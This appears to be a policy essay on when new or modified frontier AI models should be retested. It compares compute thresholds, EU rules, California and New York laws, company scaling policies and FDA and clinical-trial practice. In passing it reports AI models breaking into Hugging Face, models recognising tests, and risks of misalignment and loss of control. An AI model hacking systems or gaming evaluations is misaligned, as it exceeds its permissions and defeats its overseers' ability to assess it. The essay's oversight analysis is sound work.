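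This threshold is a rough guide to a model's capability, and through that to its risk, but it does not measure any of the four criteria directly. It applies equally to a model unlike any before it and to a close copy of an earlier one.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. These rules use exposure most clearly where the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

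### When a modified model counts as new

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵ more without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, and the developer's duties continue throughout.

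The one-third rule tracks distance from precedent, but it measures the effort behind a change instead of its effect. A company can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Another company might use a third of that compute to improve the model's Finnish. London's test for operations, which counts only differences likely to matter to patients, would rank the first change as more novel than the second.

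The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to that test. A developer that has signed it can do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have been through a full risk assessment itself. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm.
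- It scores no higher than the reference model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in its architecture, abilities, behavior or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The third condition covers mechanism, which hardly any other rule mentions. Requiring that the reference model be fully assessed avoids the long chains of comparisons that built up under the FDA's test of substantial equivalence. The Code lets developers disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk, but a new flagship model will usually score too high to qualify. The exemption is therefore most useful for smaller and cheaper versions.

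The Code also requires developers to update their risk assessments when a released model changes materially, for example because it gains new tools or can use more computing power on each task. A count of training operations does not capture these changes.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

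The law does not define a substantial modification but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. This lets the developers set the novelty threshold, though they have the most to gain from setting it high. The law also mostly requires developers to describe and follow their own testing plans, rather than prescribing particular tests. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends this division of labor as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too soon may entrench ineffective policies and waiting too long may leave people unprotected. The state therefore lets companies design their safety practices, but makes them disclose evidence and checks their claims.

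New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53 and has the same compute threshold, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving "substantially modified" undefined, since a regulator could publish a definition and revise it every year.

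### What the companies have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The company publishes a Risk Report covering its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It has 30 days to publish such an analysis for a model it uses only internally, if that model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research.

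The policy gives no figure for "significantly", though earlier versions were more specific. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last model it had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's first framework set the multiple at two, and Google DeepMind's first aimed for six. All three companies have since dropped these multiples.

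The multiples were crude, but an outsider with the right data could have checked them. Anthropic's old rule also fixed the baseline at the last fully assessed model. Under the current wording, any public analysis can move the baseline, including the system card for a minor update, so a series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this drift to about six months, but at the 2026 pace of releases, two or three new flagship models could come out in that time.

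The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. It covers new models and changes in how people can use an old one, such as the release of its weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for an assessment before a frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance.

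| Rule | Trigger | Criterion it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Risk, by proxy; exposure, in designation |
| European Commission guidelines | Modification using over a third of the original compute | Distance from precedent |
| EU Code of Practice | Model not similar enough to an assessed one | Distance, mechanism and risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 10²⁶ operations, and new or substantially modified | Risk, by proxy; distance, as the developer defines it |
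| Anthropic | "Significantly more capable" | Distance |
| OpenAI | Plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability | Risk |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or better performance | Distance |

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another review.

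According to FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software and test it, and what results it must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Its plan might allow retraining on new photographs if the software still finds at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed test set and gives no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the company can't release it. If the company wants to sell the software for a use outside the plan, such as examining children, the ordinary rule applies.

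Congress also guarded against drift by requiring the FDA to compare a later device with the version of its predicate that the agency originally cleared, not with a version the manufacturer has since altered under the plan.

A plan like this would be hard to write for a whole frontier model. The mole software does one task, so the company can test nearly everything that matters about it. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model does, and retraining it to write better code might also change how it answers questions about viruses. But a developer could write plans for narrower parts of the product. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filters to reduce false alarms, a plan could have allowed the update if the new filters still blocked a fixed set of dangerous requests. Independent reviewers would then have more time for new models and new uses.

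### Most Claude models fall below the American threshold

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (reported in Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He added that "in many cases they used considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

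Some of these models had pushed the frontier of capability. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, even if it is the best in the world at finding flaws in software, so its developer has no legal duty to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10²⁶. If they do, California's threshold still covers the most capable Claude models but misses some of the next most capable. The European threshold probably covers more of them.

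The problem will grow as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ the year after that. By then, a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing either threshold.

A fixed threshold can also capture models that are not very new. As companies buy more chips, they may use more than 10²⁶ operations on routine models that differ little from well-tested ones. Compute is a poor measure of novelty in particular because it measures how much work went into a model, not how much the model differs from earlier ones.

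### The case for keeping compute

Training compute has an advantage over capability tests because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Training a large model takes months of planning and many chips. A regulator that hears about the training beforehand can ask for a testing plan while the developer can still change course. Capability tests can't begin until the model exists, and by then the developer's own staff may already be using it.

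Compute is also harder to misjudge than capability. A model can score badly because the testers asked poor questions or because it recognized the test, but neither affects the number of operations used to train it. Regulators can check a developer's figure against its records of chips and electricity, and small companies can tell immediately that they are exempt.

These advantages matter most for agreements between countries, which need something that inspectors can verify. One proposed plan would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to make dangerous use of them. That plan fails if dangerous models soon need much less compute.

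Capability triggers depend on what a model can do, however its developer achieved it. They would apply to a cheap model with a dangerous new skill but not to an expensive model without one. But somebody has to choose which skills to test and set the pass marks, and Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will settle the hardest cases.

Pretraining loss falls between the two. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower values meaning better predictions. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in method. But it is measured before the second stage, reinforcement learning, so a trigger based on loss alone could have missed the first reasoning models, whose gains came largely from that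 stage.

It is probably best to use compute as a quick first screen, with a threshold low enough to allow for better training methods, and then use capability tests to decide how much further study a model needs. Legislators could also attach the duties to developers instead of individual models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it would have to report on all its most capable models, whatever their compute. This would close much of the gap evident in Kaplan's figures, but it would not cover a new company that had never crossed the threshold.

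### Is the testing a formal study?

A rule for when to retest a model is only as useful as the testing it requires. A clinical protocol states in advance what the researchers expect, how they will measure it, who reviews the plan, when they will stop and how they will publish the results. AI developers already do some of this.

According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' frameworks often specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon. The report describes a test that resembles a controlled trial. Novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares their success rates.

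The weak point of retesting is the pass mark, because a developer that has not fixed the dangerous success rate and the sample size beforehand can easily take a small, inconclusive test as reassurance. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task without the model, and the developer decides that a rise to 30% with it would be dangerous. By the usual statistical standards, the test needs about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 20 in each group, it would miss the rise about two times in three.

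Developers also change the definitions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be improvements. Clinical researchers also amend their protocols, but they normally need a review board's approval first.

AI testing falls furthest short on independent review. At Anthropic, internal experts write the Risk Report, and the chief executive and another senior official approve it. The policy requires an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and individual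 reviewers cannot have close personal ties to anyone there.

However, the reviewers have no veto, and they are scheduled to receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. They have 30 days to comment, often on models the public is already using. By contrast, an IRB approves a study before the first patient enters it. The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is not independent.

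Outside scrutiny of AI models may increase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that go further, under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. California has already begun to build the institutions this testing would need, by passing laws on organizations that verify AI systems and on a register of AI auditors.

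### Stopping and publishing

A large clinical trial usually has an independent committee that monitors the results and recommends stopping if they cross a preset limit. Anthropic once had a similar stopping rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments do not cover.

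In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The decision shows that a developer can stop at a commercially awkward moment. But Anthropic's leaders chose to pause, and other leaders with the same evidence could have chosen to go on. A stopping rule would require a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

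OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to one. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a stated milestone. Companies would then set both the reason to stop and the condition for going on before they saw the results. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

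AI developers compare best with clinical researchers on publication. They usually publish a system card when they release a model, while the results of a clinical trial can take a year or more to appear. But clinical researchers register most trials before they begin, so readers can find out about trials with no published results. AI developers have no such register of planned tests.

Laws on reporting harm also have gaps. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California decided that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a report of a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. By contrast, a company testing a drug in the United States must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, even if the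 patient recovers. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Current testing is therefore more than a demonstration for customers, and parts of it would be suitable for a clinical trial. It is still not a formal study, mainly because the developer can choose the pass mark, judge the result and decide how to respond.

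### No patient, no clinician and no standard practice

One objection is that these rules hold AI developers to the ethics of medicine. The Belmont Report's line between practice and research depends on a doctor's aims for a particular patient. A company that releases a model has no such patient, no clinician oversees how each person uses it, and the company cannot get consent from everyone the model might affect. There is also no settled standard practice to compare a new model with, because the models that people used a year ago are already obsolete. The Commission also declined to extend its demand for formal research to social experiments.

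Much of this is correct, since neither individual consent nor a doctor's duty to put one patient first carries over to AI models. But the absence of a clinician is a reason for stricter rules. Medicine gives doctors room to innovate partly because they know the patient, owe her their loyalty and can stop if she gets worse. None of these reasons applies to a company that releases a model to millions of strangers.

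The lack of a standard practice makes it harder to choose a comparison for a new model, but the Code of Practice shows one way to do it. A developer can compare the new model with the last one that went through a full assessment. For some questions, the right comparison is with using no model at all, as in the test with novices.

The best reply is that the reasons for formal study also apply outside patient care. When a product could do an unknown amount of harm to people other than its maker, someone should assess that harm by a method that does not let the maker judge its own product. Drug and device regulators already apply this reasoning to manufacturers, who have no patients of their own. Aviation regulators apply it too. An American aircraft maker has to apply for a new type certificate if a proposed change is so extensive that regulators would need to investigate the design almost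 from scratch.

If a hospital delays a new operation to study it, operations at other hospitals do not become more dangerous. Anthropic argues that AI is different because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, and it is a serious reason not to rely on each company's promise to stop. But it does not justify going without fresh testing, because a rule that bound every developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. In its own policy, Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.
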